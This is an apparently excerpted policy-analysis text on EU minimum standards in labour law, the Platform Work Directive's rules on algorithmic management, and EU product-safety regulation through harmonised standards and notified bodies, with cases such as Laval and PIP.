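### How a minimum reaches the workplace

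The EU's Working Time Directive (2003/88) entitles every worker to at least four weeks of paid holiday a year. Each state puts this into its own law, or leaves it to agreements between employers and unions, provided it guarantees the four weeks to workers whom no agreement covers. States may require more. Austria, Denmark, France and Sweden require five weeks, while Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands require four.

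Enforcement is mostly up to the states as well. Labour inspectors can visit workplaces, unions can bargain, strike or sue, and workers can go to court. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a case in Bologna, where a court ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work. Its software gave them less access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. Union organisations brought the case under an Italian law that implements an EU directive against discrimination, so enforcing the EU minimum relied on a national law, unions and a local court.

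If a state transposes a directive late, a worker can't rely on it against a private employer, although national courts must read existing law in line with it where the wording allows. Since the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, which concerned unpaid wages that Italy had failed to guarantee, the worker may also be able to sue the state for losses caused by the delay. But few couriers would do so over a few weeks' earnings.

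### What a non-regression clause prevents

Most of these directives contain a non-regression clause, which bars states from using the new minimum as a ground for lowering existing protection. Under such a clause, France could not cite the EU minimum as its reason for cutting its five weeks of holiday to four, but it could still make the cut for another reason.

The EU's directive on fixed-term work contains a non-regression clause, but the clause does not rule out every cut in protection. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice considered a German rule on fixed-term contracts. Employers normally needed a reason to offer one, but not to people above a certain age, which Germany had lowered from 60 to 58 and then to 52. The Court found no breach of the clause, because Germany had made the last change to get older people into work and not to implement the directive. It did find that the rule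 discriminated by age. In *Angelidaki* (2009), a Greek case, the Court added that the clause concerns only cuts to the general level of protection, so a cut that affects a small group may be allowed.

The clause therefore stops a government from using a directive as an excuse to weaken existing protections, which has some value in parliamentary debate. The government can still weaken them for other reasons. For example, a state that has long entitled couriers to an answer within three days could extend the deadline to two weeks if it could plausibly say that it wanted to reduce costs for small platforms.

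### Planning duties and limits in hours

The Framework Directive on safety at work (89/391), adopted in 1989, makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". They must assess the risks, remove those they can, control the rest at source, record the assessment, and consult and train their staff. The directive lists no machines and leaves exposure limits for hazards such as noise and chemicals to more specific directives. Because it mainly regulates how employers manage risk, it adapts well to new technology. For example, a warehouse that installs software to set the pace of work must include that software in its assessment.

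A duty to ensure safety could also be an outcome rule, which an employer breaches whenever an accident happens. British law required employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the European Commission sued the United Kingdom over those words. In 2007 the Court dismissed the case (C-127/05) because the Commission had not shown that the directive made employers liable for accidents regardless of fault. So in practice, inspectors mostly judge the quality of an employer's precautions.

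In 2014 the EU's safety agency surveyed nearly 50,000 workplaces, and 76 per cent of those in the EU said they regularly assessed risks. The figure was 94 per cent in Italy and Slovenia and 37 per cent in Luxembourg, and it was lower in small firms than in large ones. Most of the workplaces that made no assessments said they already knew the risks. Employers reported all this themselves, and some of the assessments may be poor. In Denmark 76 per cent of workplaces relied mainly on their own staff to assess risks, compared with 7 per cent in Slovenia, where employers usually paid somebody else. Outside experts may assess risks better, but managers who buy a report every year may learn little from it.

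Besides the four weeks of leave, the Working Time Directive gives workers the right to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and an uninterrupted day off each week, and limits their working time to 48 hours a week on average, including overtime. These are mostly outcome rules, since the employer can draw up any roster that meets them.

Enforcing a limit on working hours requires a record of the hours worked. A Spanish union argued that Deutsche Bank had to record its staff's daily hours, and the Spanish court cited a survey in which 53.7 per cent of overtime went unrecorded. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that states must require employers to set up a reliable system for measuring daily working time (C-55/18), although the directive contains no such rule. A floor that set an outcome therefore also needed a procedural rule. A cap on wrongful suspensions would need one too, because a platform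 could otherwise avoid the cap by keeping no record of complaints.

The directive also shows how an exception can spread. Article 22 lets a state allow individual workers to agree to work more than 48 hours a week, provided that nobody suffers for refusing and the employer keeps records. Britain obtained this opt-out in the 1993 negotiations. In 2000 and 2003 the Court ruled that doctors on call at a hospital are working even while they sleep, which made the limit much more expensive for hospitals. By 2010, according to the Commission, 16 of the 27 member states used the opt-out. Five allowed it across the whole economy and 11 only in particular sectors or jobs, mostly those with a lot of on-call time.

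Consent is a weak safeguard when the person asking for it also decides who gets promoted. Drafters of AI rules might want a similar exception, for example one that lets couriers give up human review in return for faster payment. If states treated it as they have treated the exception to the 48-hour limit, more of them would use it as soon as review became costly.

### When the minimum became a maximum

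The condition that stricter national rules must be compatible with the treaties has cost unions a great deal.

In 2004 the Latvian building firm Laval sent workers to renovate a school in Vaxholm, near Stockholm. Sweden has no statutory minimum wage. Unions negotiate pay with employers and may strike to get an agreement. The builders' union asked for 145 kronor an hour and blockaded the site when Laval refused. Laval's Swedish subsidiary went bankrupt.

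The Posted Workers Directive of 1996 listed terms, including minimum pay, that a host country had to guarantee to workers whom a foreign firm sent there temporarily. It also said that this should not prevent terms more favourable to workers. Although that provision reads like a minimum floor, the Court ruled in *Laval* (C-341/05, 2007) that the host country could not use it to demand more than the listed minimum. Foreign firms could offer better terms voluntarily, or their home country could require them. The Court therefore held that the union blockade against Laval was an unjustified restriction on the firm's freedom to provide services, partly because the firm could not have known in advance what pay the union would demand.

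The legal basis explains much of this result. The 1996 directive rested on the treaty's articles on services, so its minimum protected workers but was also the most that a host country could require of foreign firms. The EU revised the directive in 2018, replacing "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration". A host country must now apply every element of pay that its law or generally applicable agreements make mandatory, and after 12 months, or 18 if the employer asks for an extension, nearly all of its labour law. Hungary and Poland challenged the revision and lost in 2020. Posted workers are better off, but reversing the effect of one judgment required a new directive, which came 11 years later.

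In *Alemo-Herron* (C-426/11, 2013), employers' rights limited how far a state could exceed the minimum. The London borough of Lewisham had moved its leisure services to a private company, and the business later passed to another, Parkwood. The workers' contracts promised them whatever pay a national body for local government agreed from time to time. Parkwood had no seat on that body and refused to pay a later increase. The EU directive on transfers of businesses let states give employees more protection than it required, and British law could be read as doing so. The Court held that states could not bind Parkwood to agreements it had no chance to negotiate, because that would undermine the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

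The judgment alarmed labour lawyers, because an employer could make a similar argument against almost any stricter rule. In a 2017 German case the Court softened it by accepting such clauses where national law lets the new employer adjust them. The Court gave states more room in *TSN* (C-609/17, 2019), which concerned Finnish collective agreements that granted more than four weeks of leave but did not let workers postpone all the leave days on which they fell ill. It found that EU law protects the four weeks and leaves the conditions for any extra days to the states. The Charter did not apply to the extra days, because a state that goes beyond the minimum in this way is not implementing EU law.

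After *TSN*, an employer can hardly use the Charter to attack extra leave, but workers can't use it to defend that leave either. Suppose Portugal shortens the two-week deadline for answering couriers' complaints to three days. A platform would probably struggle to challenge the change by relying on its freedom to conduct a business. A platform run from another state could still argue, as Laval did, that the shorter deadline hinders its services, and Portugal would have to show that the rule protects workers and goes no further than it needs to. Portugal should be able to show this, because a deadline costs little and a firm can look it up before it enters the market.

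The treaty excludes pay from the EU's labour powers. Denmark asked the Court to annul the 2022 directive on minimum wages, and in November 2025 the Court upheld most of it (C-19/23). It struck out the list of criteria that states had to consider when setting statutory minimum wages, and a rule against lowering those wages through automatic indexation, because both interfered directly in how states determine pay. It upheld the duty to promote collective bargaining and the general duty to have a procedure for setting and updating minimum wages. The EU may therefore require a delivery platform to explain how its software calculates a courier's pay, but it could not set that pay through a directive on working conditions.

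### Whether states stop at the minimum

In the earlier model of competing regions, most regions settled exactly at the common minimum. *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib, Miriam Hartlapp and Simone Leiber, found that in EU labour law, reaching the minimum was the bigger problem. The study followed six directives, on written employment contracts, pregnant workers, working time, young workers, parental leave and part-time work, in the 15 states that were then members, 90 cases in all. States transposed a directive on time and almost fully correctly in only about a dozen cases. In more than two thirds, they needed at least two years beyond the deadline to get the law essentially right.

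The four researchers attributed the pattern to national habits. Denmark, Finland and Sweden usually treated compliance as a duty. In a second group, including Germany and Britain, compliance depended on whether the government liked the directive. In a third, including France and Greece, the administration often neglected directives until somebody complained. The researchers also found that some states voluntarily exceeded the minimum when transposing directives. In a later study, Falkner, Treib and Elisabeth Holzleithner examined three directives in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. They placed these countries, along with Ireland and Italy, in a further group, the "world of dead letters", where the law looks good but has little effect.

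In 2017 the European Commission published an evaluation of 24 directives on safety at work, covering the 27 states that were members between 2007 and 2012. It found that many states had stricter or more detailed rules than the directives required. That doesn't prove that the minimum requirements encouraged stricter rules, since some of those rules were older than the directives. Similarly, Sweden and France had five weeks of paid leave long before the EU required four.

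Workers' actual rights can also exceed the minimum by more than their country's statutes suggest. German law requires four weeks of leave, but collective agreements commonly provide about six. Overall, the evidence suggests that minimum standards in labour law don't lead stricter countries to weaken their protections, and that lawmakers should worry more about states that adopt the rules late or copy them into law without enforcing them.

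### What the platform work directive requires

The European Union's directive on platform work applies these techniques to software that manages people. With some exceptions, its rules on algorithms cover both employed and self-employed workers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work. Platforms may not try to predict whether somebody will join a union or strike, or infer matters such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or religion. They may not identify a person by searching a database of faces or fingerprints. These bans apply from the start of recruitment.

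Platforms must also tell workers which systems monitor them and which decisions software takes or supports, with the main factors and their relative weight. The courier whose account the fraud software locked would have several rights:

| When | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Before the suspension | Have a human being take the decision |
| By the day it takes effect | Give written reasons |
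| On request, without undue delay | Explain the decision and give her access to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it |
| Within two weeks of her request for review | Reply in writing, with adequate reasons |
| Within two weeks of the suspension, if it infringed her rights | Correct it, or compensate her if it can't |

The last two deadlines do not fit together well. If she complains ten days after the suspension, the platform has until day 24 to answer, but it should already have corrected an unlawful decision by day 14. A careful platform would therefore have to check suspensions without waiting for complaints, which the drafters may have intended.

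Sorting the main provisions by type shows how precise the steps are and how vague the results:

| Provision | Type of rule | Difficulty in enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain data | Procedural: they rule out methods, whatever the result | Inspectors need access to the software and its logs |
| Information, human decision, written reasons, reply to complaints | Procedural | The human may approve whatever the software suggests |
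| Evaluation of automated decisions every two years, with workers' representatives | Management, with a fixed interval | The platform evaluates itself |
| Assessment of risks to safety and health | Management, modelled on the 1989 directive | As with the 1989 directive, the assessment may be poor |
| Correction of decisions that infringe rights | Outcome, with a deadline | Somebody has to establish the infringement |
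| No undue pressure on workers | Outcome | A court has to decide what is undue |

If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent further such decisions, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay for an expert of the workers' choice, so that their representatives don't have to rely on the platform's account of its own software.

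The directive's rule on suspensions is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that a "human being" take the decision. By contrast, the directive requires the contact person and the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems to have competence, training and authority. Nor does the rule expressly set other conditions for an effective review, such as enough time for each case, although a court might well refuse to call it a decision when an employee confirms hundreds of suspensions a day.

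The directive sets no numerical limit on wrongful suspensions. Platforms must report how many people work for them and, on request, average hours and income, but not how many accounts they suspend or how many suspensions they reverse. This is a missed opportunity, because large delivery platforms are among the few deployers whose results an outsider could measure. A state could require platforms to publish suspension and reversal figures, and later limit wrongful suspensions.

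States may exceed the minimum rights for employed workers, because the EU's platform work directive lets them apply or introduce rules "more favourable to platform workers", whom it defines as people in an employment relationship. For the self-employed, the rules on algorithms are based on the EU's power over personal data, and the directive allows "more specific rules" on information, oversight and review. A shorter deadline for a reply would probably count as more specific, but only a court can settle this. Self-employed people who count as business users under an older EU regulation don't get the directive's right to an explanation and review.

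Much therefore depends on who counts as employed. The directive presumes employment where facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final text leaves the test to national law and practice, so states that transpose the same provision can cover very different numbers of couriers.

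The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce the directive's rules on algorithms where they concern personal data, and can impose the same maximum fines, up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. Other authorities enforce the remaining duties. Courts can order platforms to disclose evidence, and unions can support workers in proceedings. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other, because people who work for the same company but not in the same place might otherwise never learn that the software had suspended many of them at around the same time.

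The non-regression clause expressly covers existing procedures for deciding who is employed and the existing rights of workers' representatives. Collective agreements may replace the directive's rules on safety and on consultation with different arrangements that respect workers' overall protection. They may not replace the rules on suspension and review in this way, and the directive has no individual opt-out like the one for the 48-hour week.

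### Four states on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten more states had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

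At the deadline, the Commission urged states to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Its usual next step is a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to respond. It sent such letters in September over several other directives (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Fines come much later. In 2025, the Court fined Spain, Belgium and Ireland for missing the August 2022 deadline to transpose the EU's directive on work-life balance. Spain had to pay 6.8 million euros plus 19,700 euros for each further day of delay.

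By early June 2026 Slovakia, Italy and Lithuania had also introduced the EU's directive on pay transparency, according to Teraz.sk's *SR, Taliansko a Litva zaviedli smernicu o transparentnom odmeňovaní* (2026). Falkner and colleagues would not have picked the early states as models, since they placed Italy and Slovakia in the "world of dead letters". Administrations change in twenty years, and Italian courts have been active on platform work, so the label may no longer fit. Still, early transposition is a poor guide to whether a courier in Bratislava will get a serious answer within two weeks.

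A state that is late in transposing the Platform Work Directive is not necessarily lenient. Denmark leaves much of its labour law to unions and employers, and their negotiations take time. Germany's plans are more modest. In May 2026 its government did not intend to extend the rules beyond platform work, although it was considering whether to make platforms employ their couriers directly instead of using subcontractors (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on the German debate, presents transposition as a chance to improve on the minimum. Greek couriers see it the same way, and in October fourteen of their unions asked the labour ministry for stronger protection than before (Simits, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*, 2026).

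Stawiska reports that other unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The non-regression clause would give these unions an argument in court, but after *Mangold* they would have to show that the cut was linked to the directive. Unions also worry about the Commission's campaign against "gold-plating", which means adding national requirements to EU rules. According to Finunions' *Komission työohjelma painottaa edelleen kilpailukykyä ja sääntelyn purkamista* (2026), from the Finnish trade unions' Brussels office, an agreement on gold-plating could undermine states' right to protect workers better than the EU minimum, and in the worst case even rights in collective agreements. Such an agreement could not remove a right that the treaty gives to states, but it could make governments more reluctant to use that right. A legislature that has promised not to gold-plate has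 in effect turned the floor into a uniform rule for itself, as some American states have done in environmental law.

### Extending the rules to all employees

Platforms were the first employers to use software to manage workers, and others have followed. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies already used AI or algorithmic management. A warehouse employee whose shifts and targets are set by software has fewer specific rights than a platform courier. The AI Act covers only some of these tools and the GDPR concerns personal data, so a system can comply with both and still set unreasonable targets. The AI Act allows the EU and its member states to adopt stronger protections for workers when employers use AI.

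The European Parliament cannot propose laws itself, so in December 2025 it formally asked the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, covering transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation of workers (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*). According to the news agency Agence Europe, the Commission replied that it would respond with a legislative act, subject to the results of its consultation with unions and employers, but gave few details.

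The Commission has since made algorithmic management one of five areas in a broader initiative, the Quality Jobs Act, alongside safety and health, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. It consulted 34 European organisations, 22 of them for employers, at the first stage, and held a second stage from July to 28 September 2026 (European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026)). According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. Publication is due on 15 December 2026, and unions have asked the Commission to rework the plan, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026).

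BusinessEurope, which represents employers, objects to the whole initiative. According to Pape, it argues that job quality in Europe is generally good and much higher than in other regions, and that the real problems are an ageing workforce and a lack of skills. Excessive regulation, it says, could harm competitiveness and undermine bargaining between employers and unions. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a law that keeps humans in control of algorithmic management.

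The employers have a point about small firms, because a bakery with fifteen employees would gain little from evaluating its shift-planning app every two years. Their objection is weaker against a right to written reasons or a named contact person, because a small employer knows its staff and can talk to them. On competitiveness, Aloisi and De Stefano cite an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the gains in productivity. Three firms that agreed to take part are thin evidence, but the result counts against the idea that consultation must slow a company down.

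Aloisi and De Stefano want a common floor that goes further than the platform rules in some respects. Employers would have to assess risks before introducing a system and throughout its use, suspend harmful systems, and remain responsible for software bought from others. They also want unions to bargain over the design of systems, since telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

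If the Commission relies on the treaty article on working conditions, as its plans suggest, any such law will set minimum rights that states may exceed. The platform work directive took five years from proposal to the deadline for states to implement it. On the same schedule, states would have to apply the new rules by the end of 2031.

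## Product safety: common requirements and technical standards

EU member states usually cannot require safer machines than EU law does, although they can legislate for longer holidays than it requires. The EU's rules on machines, toys, lifts and medical devices rest mainly on the treaty article about the internal market, and a manufacturer that meets them may sell in all 27 states. Legislators write uniform rules that mostly set the required outcomes, and engineers, many of them from industry, write the detailed procedures for achieving them. The EU developed this approach in the 1980s and later built much of the AI Act on it.

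### From a liqueur to the New Approach

In the 1970s the German retail group Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required at least 25 per cent in such drinks. The German government argued, among other things, that weak spirits get people used to alcohol more easily than strong ones. In 1979 the Court of Justice rejected this argument (case 120/78). It ruled that a state must normally admit a product lawfully made and sold in another state, a principle called mutual recognition.

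The ruling still let states block imports for good reasons, such as protecting health or consumers. It helped liqueur importers more than makers of metal presses, because a government could justify keeping out a foreign press by citing workers who had lost fingers in similar machines, so free trade in dangerous products required common rules.

Governments wrote these rules slowly because the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, put the technical details into the law and had to agree on them unanimously. In 1978 it adopted an entire directive on tractor drivers' seats.

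In May 1985 the Council changed course with a resolution known as the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential requirements, meaning the level of safety a product had to reach, and European standards bodies would work out the technical details. Manufacturers would not have to follow the standards, but every member state would have to presume that a product built to them met the law. Two years later a treaty change let ministers adopt most internal market laws by qualified majority, so a single government could no longer hold one up over a technical detail.

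In 2008 the EU turned the technique into the New Legislative Framework, a set of model provisions that lawmakers copy into each product law. About 30 EU acts now follow it, according to the Product Compliance Institute (2025), a trade information service.

### A metal press, from requirement to certificate

Some hydraulic presses that bend steel sheets require the operator to place each sheet between the tools by hand. The tools then close with enough force to crush a wrist, so the maker needs a safety function that stops the press when a hand comes near.

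The Machinery Directive of 2006 governs such a press until January 2027, when a regulation with a similar structure replaces it. Its essential requirements say that protective devices must ensure that "persons cannot reach moving parts while the parts are moving". If a component of the device fails, the press must stop or be unable to start. These are outcome rules, so the maker can use a cage, a light beam or a device not yet invented. The directive also has a management rule, which requires the maker to assess the risks of the press and document how the design deals with them. A few requirements are more specific, such as the requirement that most machines have an emergency stop.

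Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. The three bodies are CEN, CENELEC for electrical products, and ETSI for telecommunications. Committees of experts draft the text, national standards organisations vote on it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a maker that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

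Many presses use a light curtain, a row of infrared beams in front of the tools. When a hand breaks a beam, the press stops. The curtain has to stand far enough away for the press to stop before the hand gets there. The 2010 edition of the standard EN ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

K is the assumed speed of a hand, 2,000 millimetres per second, and T is the time that the curtain and the press together need to stop. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it, and is zero for a curtain fine enough to detect a fingertip. If stopping takes 0.2 seconds, the curtain must stand at least 400 millimetres from the tools. If worn valves lengthen the stopping time to 0.24 seconds, the distance rises to 480 millimetres. With this formula, any workshop can apply the directive's requirement using a timer and a tape measure.

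Reliability is much harder to test than stopping time. For presses that people load by hand, the standards require safety controls to meet the highest of five reliability levels, which is less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the earlier arithmetic for checking decisions, an engineer would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to show this by trial, or some 3,400 years on one press. The standards therefore require engineers to calculate the rate from component data and to include features such as duplicate circuits that monitor each other. Even for machinery, which engineers can test as often as they like, some outcomes are too rare to measure by trial.

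Makers of most machines check for themselves that their products meet the requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. The directive lists hand-loaded presses among the riskier machines, but their makers may still do the check themselves if they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they can go to a notified body, a private assessor that a state has authorised and reported to the Commission.

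If the maker replaces the light curtain with a camera and software that recognises hands, and no harmonised standard covers the combination, an assessor examines the maker's technical file and tests a sample press. The assessor would measure the stopping time and try to defeat the camera with dark gloves, poor lighting and oil on the lens. If the press passes, the assessor issues a type-examination certificate, which the maker must submit for review every five years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and can sell the press anywhere in the EU.

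| Layer | Who is responsible | What it means for the press | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | EU legislators | Nobody can reach the tools while they move | Mostly outcome |
| Risk assessment and technical file | The maker | A record of each hazard and how the design deals with it | Management |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Light curtain at least 400 mm away, duplicate circuits | Mostly procedural, and voluntary |
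| Conformity check | The maker or a notified body | Measured stopping time, sample tests, certificate | Procedural |

A lawmaker can therefore offer firms both an outcome rule and a procedural rule instead of choosing one for all of them. A small workshop can follow the standard without working out the safety distance from first principles, and an inventive firm can depart from the standard if it undergoes an outside assessment.

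### What states may still do

The legislators' requirements are uniform. Under the directive, a state may not prohibit or restrict the sale of a press that complies, so Portugal cannot require a second light curtain. But the press is also work equipment, and EU labour law sets only a minimum floor for how employers use it. Portugal may therefore require employers to train press operators for a month, or to have a colleague within earshot, as long as its rules do not force anyone to modify the machine. For a machine with AI in it, much of what people mean by human oversight would fall under the rules for employers, which states can make stricter.

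German authorities wanted certain construction products, including pipe seals, insulation and doors, to carry a national mark as well as the CE mark, because they thought the harmonised standards left out important safety properties. In 2014 the Court ruled against Germany (C-100/13). A state that considers a standard inadequate must challenge it through EU procedures and may not add its own approval in the meantime.

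Those procedures sometimes work. In 2015, after an objection from a member state, the Commission withdrew the presumption of conformity from the part of a standard on earth-moving machines that covered the driver's view. The standard had allowed designs in which drivers could not properly see people close to the machine. A state that finds a dangerous product on its market must also remove it, even if it carries the CE mark, and the Commission then decides whether the removal was justified.

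Governments that ask to keep stricter national rules under Article 114 have had mixed results. Germany wanted to keep its own limits on heavy metals in toys, and in 2015 the Court upheld the Commission's refusal for arsenic, antimony and mercury because Germany had not shown that its limits protected children better. Denmark persuaded the Court in 2003 to annul the Commission's refusal of its stricter limits on nitrites in meat. A state has to support its case with toxicological evidence, which a small country may struggle to produce.

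### Standards that arrive late

A European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), so a new law can take effect before its standards are ready. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, before the Commission had listed any harmonised standards for it. The first list came two months later and contained five, all on sterilisation or biological testing. Manufacturers could still follow older or international standards, but these gave no presumption of conformity, so manufacturers had to persuade an assessor that the standards were good enough.

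The Commission's fallback is a common specification, a technical text that it adopts itself and that also gives a presumption of conformity. Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that industry criticised a plan to allow such specifications in more product laws, because firms want to keep an industry-led process. Under a political deal of June 2026, the Commission may only adopt a specification without first asking the standards bodies as a last resort. It must then explain which alternatives failed, and the power lapses after 48 months.

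In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium warns that extending these fallback specifications before the wider reform of standard-setting could create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also notes that nobody has settled who holds the copyright when a specification borrows from an existing standard.

### Private drafters and public law

Industry dominates drafting partly because the people with the relevant knowledge, such as how a press valve wears out, mostly work for manufacturers. Their employers also pay for their time and travel, which few trade unions or patient groups can match. Consumer, environmental, union and small-business organisations receive EU funding to take part, but the national standards bodies cast the votes. The Commission's own evaluation, which Ashton summarises, found that too narrow a range of interests took part.

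Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business bodies, also calls for stronger representation of small companies. Representation is a concern in AI standards too, where the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed a complaint about secrecy and the mix of experts.

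It is hard to prove that industry's influence weakens standards, because nobody can compare a standard with the one a different committee would have written. The earth-moving machines case suggests that it may, since the people at risk were on foot near the digger and were unlikely to have a seat on the committee. The concern is greater when a requirement involves values as well as physics. Engineers can work out how fast a hand moves, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed cancers or wrongful suspensions are acceptable. BusinessEurope seems to see the problem too. According to Ashton, it wants the Commission to check each proposal early to keep political questions out of standards committees.

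Courts have made it harder to treat standards as private documents. James Elliott Construction used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. Elliott repaired it at its own expense and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, partly because the rock did not meet a harmonised standard. In 2016 the Court of Justice held (C-613/14) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. Although a private body writes the standard, the Commission requests it, supervises the work and publishes the reference. Irish law still governed what the supplier owed under its contract, so the standard did not decide the whole dispute.

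People should be able to read standards that are part of the law. Standards bodies sell their standards, often for more than a hundred euros each, and use the income to fund their work. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for four standards on toys and on nickel in items such as jewellery. The Commission refused access in order to protect the copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups (C-588/21 P), because people need access to the text of the law to rely on it or to check whether a product complies with it.

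A Commission official told a hearing in March 2026 that standards should be public, free and accessible, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), an EU advisory body. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC want a narrower reform. In their response to the EU's single market strategy, they supported free reading access but insisted on keeping their copyright (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). In 2024, ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose standards Europe often adopts, went to court over the Commission's disclosures. Their objection has some merit. If the owners of international standards refused to let them be given away, Europe could lose the use of those standards, and a press maker that exports to Japan would then have to follow two sets of rules.

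Ashton reports that the rulings have further slowed the delivery of standards. Once the Court had made standards part of EU law, the Commission had more reason to scrutinise each draft before publishing a reference to it. A process that is open to the public and legally sound will probably never be as quick as agreement among a few engineers, and lawmakers who send contested questions to standards committees should allow for the delay.

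### Assessors who need their clients

Manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess their products. A manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that a state has authorised for its kind of product, and the certificate is valid in every state. The essential requirements are uniform, but each state authorises its own notified bodies. If one state is lax about which bodies it authorises, manufacturers from any state can use them, which leads notified bodies to compete by lowering their standards toward the minimum.

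The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how little an assessor may find. PIP made breast implants, which fell into the highest risk class, and the German assessor TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had not declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never examined the implants or the business records that would have shown what PIP was buying. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the evidence.

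In March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants, the French regulator inspected the site and stopped the sales. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation, and a court sent Mas to prison for fraud.

As with New Zealand's builders, the manufacturer was bankrupt, so the victims turned to the party that had approved the work. A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled (C-219/15) that the old rules gave assessors no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. Assessors had to take all the necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, after years of contradictory judgments in France, an appeal court there found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

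TÜV Rheinland was a reputable firm and can fairly say that PIP deceived it. Journalists tested how assessors would handle a bad product whose flaws were not hidden. In 2012, reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a company and a hip implant, modelled on a real one that its maker had recalled. Their file included data showing that the implant would shed harmful amounts of metal into the body. They approached assessors in several countries, and one in the Czech Republic indicated that it would approve the design. Two years later, a Dutch television programme presented assessors with a net from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh, and three of them saw no serious obstacle.

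No assessor issued a certificate in either test, and a full review might have caught the problem. The reporters also looked for weak assessors, so their results cannot show how common they were. But a manufacturer with a bad product would look for them too, and would need to find only one.

There is better evidence that how assessors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with polluting factories, which had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely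 to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

The EU could copy part of this by having a public body assign assessors to manufacturers. Choosing at random among assessors qualified for the product would address the usual objection, that an assessor who knows pacemakers may know nothing about presses. Where only two or three firms in Europe can assess a product, random assignment would change little, and paying those firms from a central fund or repeating some of their tests would do more.

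### What stricter rules did to medical devices

After the PIP scandal, the Commission and national experts began to inspect assessors of medical devices jointly, so that no state decided alone who was competent. The number of assessors fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 within several years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further by requiring assessors to apply again for authorisation, visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples. It also required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers, and many products that they had previously certified themselves now needed an assessor.

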